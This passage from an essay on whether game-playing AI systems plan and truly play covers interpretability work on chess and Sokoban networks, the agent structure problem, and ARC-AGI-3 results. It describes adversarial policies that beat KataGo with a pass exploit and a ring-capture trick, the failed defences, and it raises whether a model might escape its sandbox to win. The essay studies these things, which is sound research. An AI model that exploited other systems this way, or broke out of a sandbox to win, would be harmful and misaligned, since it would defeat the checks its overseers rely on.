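The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a smaller, weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, then checkmates by moving a rook to the square h4. A network that looks ahead should have some internal record of h4 while choosing the knight move.

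The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them through 15 layers. To find out which squares mattered, the team ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the numbers for a single square from the second run into the first. They chose alterations that changed the network's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network, so that the test would detect more than simple pattern recognition.

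Copying the numbers for the square of the player's move after next, such as h4, did unusual damage. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Each puzzle also had 61 squares with no special role. For the most damaging of these in each puzzle, the average effect would have cut the probability from 50% only to about 37%.

Two further experiments supported the same conclusion. The team found a component that often carries information from the later move's square to the immediate move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero sometimes did serious harm, and typically did much more harm than zeroing the component's other 4,095 numbers together. The team also trained a simple decoder to read the later move's square from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of decoder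 trained on a network with random parameters.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but it comes from positions the team chose because look-ahead was likely there. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent replied on a different square from the player's first move, rather than, say, capturing a sacrificed piece there. The team also followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares that line with others, as Drescher's definition requires.

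Cruz (2025) addressed both limits in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz found signs of the fifth and even the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the seventh seemed near the limit of the network's look-ahead. There was also evidence that the network can consider several branches, and the importance of future squares varied a lot between types of puzzle. So the network probably does compare some branches, but it has no uniform procedure like the recursive program's.

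### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest case of an internal plan comes from a simpler game, Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a small maze onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without built-in search or a supplied model of what each move does.

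Bush and colleagues trained simple decoders to predict from the network's internal state, for each square, whether the network would later step onto it or push a box from it, and in which direction. These decoders did better than decoders given only the picture of the level. The researchers could watch a route form over several rounds of internal computation before the first move, and routes often grew from the boxes and the targets at the same time. Extra rounds of computation improved the plan.

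They then changed the plan by adding the pattern for a different route to the network's internal numbers, and the network often followed the new route. This result matters more than the decoding, because a decoder can find information that a network never uses. Taufeeque and colleagues later traced how parts of the network extend a route square by square.

A network can give right answers without having learned a general method. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites work showing that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. Success at a task that people solve by planning doesn't show that a network plans, so someone has to look inside each network to find out.

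### What a planner inside a policy would show

Finding a planner in a network rules out the simplest description of it, as a list of situations with a move stored for each. It also gives some reason to expect good moves in positions unlike any in training, since looking ahead can work there too. But the network may still play a different move from the one the planner ranks highest.

Sandmann and colleagues showed this in the same Leela network. They worked out which move the network would have made if its computation had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first partway through but not at the end. Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which had a forced checkmate.

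The look-ahead still worked. Repeating the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles showed that the later moves were still readable and still affected the output, although somewhat less. But the last layers now favoured safe moves. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced it with a quiet move.

To test this explanation, the team altered the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 puzzles it had previously missed, but it lost 129 others, while changes in random directions helped far less. The preference for safety presumably helps in ordinary games.

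The network had learned to imitate the results of a search, and when the team ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average weight of 93%, so the training method did not cause the errors either. An inspector who found only the look-ahead would therefore predict the network's move incorrectly in thousands of positions. Someone who saw only the wrong moves might mistakenly conclude that the network did not look ahead.

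A planner may also be able to work toward only one aim. Leela's network takes the position as input but no information about what counts as winning, so it would fail the adaptation test for the same reason as AlphaGo's policy network. Finding a planner that takes the aim as an input, as the recursive program does, would be much stronger evidence of an agent.

Finding a planner in the network would not settle whether it understands chess. Searle would regard look-ahead as more symbol manipulation, and no decoder can prove him wrong. The lack of a planner would also settle little, since people who play from memory are still agents.

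### Whether acting like an agent requires being built like one

Inspecting networks one at a time is slow, so it would help to know whether behaviour alone can ever reveal structure. In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Roughly, the question is whether a system that reliably gets good results in many different surroundings must contain something like a model of the world, a goal, and a process that uses the model to choose actions.

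Block's machine, which looks up its moves in a table, shows that a system can behave like an agent without being built like one. Yudkowsky's answer is to also count an agent-like architecture in the system's history, such as a search program that filled in the table. Alex Altair, who calls the question of whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture the agent structure problem, proposed in 2024 to consider only policies too short to be tables. The conjecture is then that a short program that does well in most environments must be built at least approximately like an agent.

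The counting game makes the conjecture plausible and shows why the range of environments matters. Under the original rules alone, the shortest good program is probably the remainder rule, which does no planning. But the recursive program is far shorter than the booklet when it has to play under all the sets of rules that the booklet covers. Planning gives the shortest program only when there are enough different games to play. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, and it is hard to state because it needs a definition of agent-like structure that doesn't just describe one favourite design.

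The existing theorems, like the earlier result about the doctor's treatment policy, concern the information that a system must contain, which is a slightly different matter. For example, in 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that if a system can pursue many goals requiring several steps, anyone who can see which actions it picks for which goals can work out approximately how its environment responds to actions. The reconstruction is more accurate the better the system is and the longer the goals it can handle.

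The theorem constrains what a capable policy must contain. But a large enough lookup table would also meet this constraint, so the theorem does not show that anything inside the system uses the information to compare actions.

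## Judging today's game-playing AI

In 2024, Lantz claimed that no existing AI could play a game. His main evidence was that amateurs could repeatedly beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. These surprising losses support his claim only if they show that KataGo lacks something a player needs. In 2026, a professional beat KataGo without using the amateurs' trick, and language models began to win games whose rules nobody had explained to them. Both developments are also relevant to his claim.

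### The attack on KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores the promising moves further. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker started with random settings and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose almost every game against the full program, so the team started with early versions of KataGo, then moved to stronger ones, and finally let KataGo search more.

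The first successful attacker exploited the way a game ends. A Go game is over when both players pass, and the rules KataGo trained under give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed before capturing them, the attacker passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

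A new attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a deeper weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet human amateurs could beat the attacker, which had learned to defeat KataGo but not to play Go well.

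People could also copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other people used the trick against four more Go programs.

### Attempts to repair it

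In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon won hardly any games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after the developers had more than doubled such training. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

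The team also tried nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the latest KataGo. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker at moderate levels of search. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defender, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. More search cut that attacker's wins to 4% at 4,096 visits, although the attacker from the last round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

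The last defence was a new Go program built on a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's kind caused the weakness. The new program won two of three games against professionals but lost 78% of its games against a ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn to handle rings.

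Any one fixed attack was easy to defend against, but new attackers kept finding variants. The new rings were no harder for people to handle than the old ones, and an experienced player can easily tell a novice how to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that would update the Go program while its opponent is still learning to exploit it. KataGo has no such defence, which is close to what Lantz was complaining about.

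### What KataGo cannot see

Lantz infers from the attack that KataGo and similar programs "can't see that they are losing". This could mean either that KataGo misjudges its position during a game or that it doesn't register a series of defeats.

KataGo does misjudge its position. Wang and colleagues found that it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often corrected this estimate only one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. But a program can only make this mistake if it estimates who is winning. A person who walks into a trap while sure of winning makes the same kind of mistake, and is still playing the game.

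Lantz is right about the series of defeats. The KataGo in these experiments was a fixed policy, so it could not learn from earlier games to guard against rings, and it had the same weakness in its thousandth game as in its first.

KataGo's losses from either kind of failure don't show that it isn't playing, because how easily an opponent can beat something is very weak evidence about whether it is a player. A small child who loses to almost anyone who tries is still playing, while the winning card for the counting game does not play, even though a user who moves first and follows it correctly can't lose.

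The objection that KataGo fails to notice and respond is more serious, but it also has a counterexample. Imagine a chess player who can't form new memories and falls into the same trap every afternoon. She studies the board, tries to win, and answers her opponent's moves, so it would be strange to say she isn't playing chess. Like KataGo, she can't learn from one game to the next. This inability counts against KataGo as an agent, because after training it fails the adaptation test unless we count its developers as part of the system. Lantz needs a further reason to think the inability also counts against KataGo as a player.

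Lantz counts the developers' response to the losses as the playing. It does look like something players do, but coaches do it too. A boxing coach may notice that a boxer keeps dropping their left hand, care about it, and change the training, but the boxer is still the one fighting. Similarly, KataGo makes the moves against the opponent, even though the developers revise the strategy. The developers also revised it for well over a year without removing the weakness, so if persistently failing to fix a flaw disqualified a player, it would disqualify them as well.

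Another reply is that people have weaknesses an opponent can prepare for. Chess professionals study one another's games to find openings that a rival handles badly. The attack on KataGo was an extreme form of this, because the attacker could practise against an exact copy for as long as the researchers paid for the computers. Nobody can practise against an exact copy of a person, so we don't know how many tricks would work on one.

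This reply explains why KataGo had a weakness that an attacker could find, but not why the weakness lasted. A human champion might lose once or twice by building a ring, but would very likely stop building them long before losing 973 games out of 1,000 that way.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which gave him two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

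In an interview with Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse valued the match's handicap at about 18 points, so in the third game Shin gave up only about 7 points of his lead. Professionals have often played casual online games against the Go program FineArt with the same handicap and a minute per move, and FineArt wins about 90% of them.

KataGo was not at its strongest. Its developers had trained a mode for handicap games by having KataGo with a lot of search play against KataGo with little. In this mode the program plays more aggressively, on the assumption that its opponent can't find the best reply. Someone has to turn the mode on, and Morse understood that it was off for the match. Without it, KataGo could not adjust its play in response to the extra stones. According to Morse, the program registered that it was losing but did not treat the match as a handicap game.

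KataGo also has no information that its opponent is human. In the second game it entered a famous opening sequence that fills a whole corner. According to Morse, KataGo expected the complications to be too hard for anyone meeting them for the first time. But Shin had memorised the sequence and learned the right answers from KataGo. The program had in effect supplied both sides' moves in that corner, but Shin was still a player, just as a blackjack customer who has memorised the strategy card is.

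Shin also changed his approach between games. In the first, KataGo's opening move was so odd that he thought the program was trying to exploit him. He played too cautiously, then felt forced to attack, and lost the fight that followed. He regretted the quality of the game and resolved to at least reach the closing stage of the next one. In the third game, he gave up points to keep the position simple, but was careful not to give up too many.

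Shin fits Lantz's description of a player very well. He noticed what had gone wrong, cared about it, and used what he knew about how KataGo chooses moves to do something different. KataGo began each game having learned nothing from the one before. According to Morse, the match's sponsors plan to set KataGo to play more strongly next year, so people will again adjust the program in response to the result.

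Morse calls KataGo "just a Go player". He says that KataGo and Shin both make mistakes an opponent could hunt for, and that doing so would be rude in either case. He doubts that the known ring attacks would still work, and thinks it would have been "lame" for Shin to try one. Lantz suggested that KataGo's play was almost all tactics and that Shin had reintroduced strategy at a higher level, but Morse disagreed. He thought Shin was better than KataGo at reading out sequences of moves in this match, while KataGo was far better at judging whether the resulting position was good.

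Morse's comparison is a good answer to the objection that exploitable mistakes disqualify KataGo as a player. It doesn't address whether KataGo cares or knows that Go is a game, and he may have been using "player" in the everyday sense, as Lantz did in the interview when he asked how Go had changed now that people have access to "superhuman Go players".

### Games that come without rules

KataGo's developers gave it the rules of Go. A system that has to work out the rules for itself is a harder test of Lantz's claim, because it can't be just a complete set of instructions for one game. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that creates tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games whose rules the player has to work out.

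The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which a player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a square. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the ideas from earlier ones. The foundation keeps most of the games secret to stop developers from training on them.

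Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on first meeting. It then scores an AI system by how many actions it needs. If a fairly good human tester needed h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system scores

(h/a)²

for that level, with a limit on the credit for beating the human. A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

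At the launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.5%. This gives some support to Lantz, since even in 2026 the leading models did very badly in an unfamiliar game. But a system with a low score may still be playing, just as a child who never gets past the tutorial is still playing.

The scores also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. A team at Duke University built one that let a model run code to search through its own past moves. This harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation excludes specially built harnesses from its official results because it doesn't want to measure the intelligence of the people who designed them. Lantz has the same worry about KataGo, whose developers did the noticing for it.

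In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness was lowering models' scores. In one game the paper describes, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations.

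ARC Prize now reports results under two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also uses the company's own methods for retaining the model's reasoning between moves. So the score depends partly on whether we count the model's memory as part of the player. Including it seems reasonable, since we would not ask a person to forget their reasoning after every move. This is different from including a harness designed with particular games in mind, because memory contains no advice about how to win.

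Scores then rose quickly. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in ARC Prize's table of results, which also required the adapted setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The table also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

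### Models that write their own strategies

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with a sandbox where it could write and run code. For each game, the model built its own tools, including programs to read the board, search for moves and plan ahead. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through, then one for combat and a third to predict the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

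Like the recursive program for the counting game, each of these programs can calculate moves only for the kind of game its author had in mind. Astra, the model that wrote them, could revise a program that turned out to be inadequate, unlike the people who submit programs in Tennenholtz's framework, who can't revise them after seeing how the game goes.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that works similarly but uses a much smaller, openly available model. The system makes a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then records in files which guesses it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It also saves reusable scripts. The files remain available when the conversation grows too long for the model to process at once. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on a single graphics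 processor without internet access.

No one trained this model on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its conversation and its files. KataGo's developers had to notice a weakness, collect positions that showed it, and retrain the network. Frieder's system can detect a mistake about a rule during a game and change its strategy in the same run.

People still did much of the work. Frieder credits the result to many choices about design and training, and one competition entry used a version of the model that had already had extra reinforcement learning. ARC Prize likewise attributes Astra's results with the sandbox to the model and its tools together, since the human testers could not run code. But these people prepared the system for unfamiliar games in general, without working out the rules or winning moves of the particular game it faced.

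### Which conditions the systems meet

The table compares KataGo with a leading language model in ARC-AGI-3 and with a program that such a model writes during a game.

| Condition | KataGo | Language model | Program the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes moves in a seat | yes | yes | only when something runs it |
| Works out the rules for itself | no | yes | no |
| Can tell one game from another | no | yes | usually not |
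| Changes its approach after failing, without outside help | no | yes, within a game | no |
| Tries to win | in a thin sense | at least in a thin sense | in a thin sense |
| Cares about the result in a richer sense | no evidence of it | disputed | no |
| Accepts the rules for the sake of playing | no | disputed | no |

The test can't show whether a language model would notice a game that nobody had pointed out, or would choose to play one, because the official instructions at launch began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has to work out what counts as winning, but it is told that there is a game and that it should try to win. The human testers also knew that they had come to play games, so the instructions are no reason to treat the model differently from them.

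The scores also don't show whether the model cares. Someone who follows Brian Cantwell Smith will say that the instruction to win only gave it a target. But the foundation also gave its human testers a reason to win, paying them $5 for each game they solved. A few of them rushed through with little effort and were presumably still playing, though the foundation left their sessions out of its analysis.

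To judge whether a model accepts the rules, it would help to know what it does when it could win more easily by going outside the game. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox. Astra may have accepted the game's restrictions, or it may never have considered the alternative. A person who has never thought of cheating may also lack the attitude to the rules that Suits describes.

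It is also unclear how far the abilities extend. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, found Astra impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says that the key question is how robustly it can build models of new situations, and that nobody outside the company knows much about how it works. ARC Prize points out that its games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. The games also don't pit the model against an opponent who has spent months looking for its weaknesses, as KataGo's attackers did. A language model might well have weaknesses as strange as the ring, and the important question for Lantz's argument would be whether it kept losing because of them.

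Lantz's claim was too strong even for KataGo, which makes moves, responds to its opponent and tries to win in the same thin sense as Dennett's chess computer. He was right that KataGo could not notice a run of defeats and do something about it. The language models of late 2026 can do this within a game, and ARC Prize publishes replays that show them trying something, failing and trying something else. Of the three things Lantz asked for, noticing and deciding are now fairly easy to observe, and only caring is still open to reasonable dispute.
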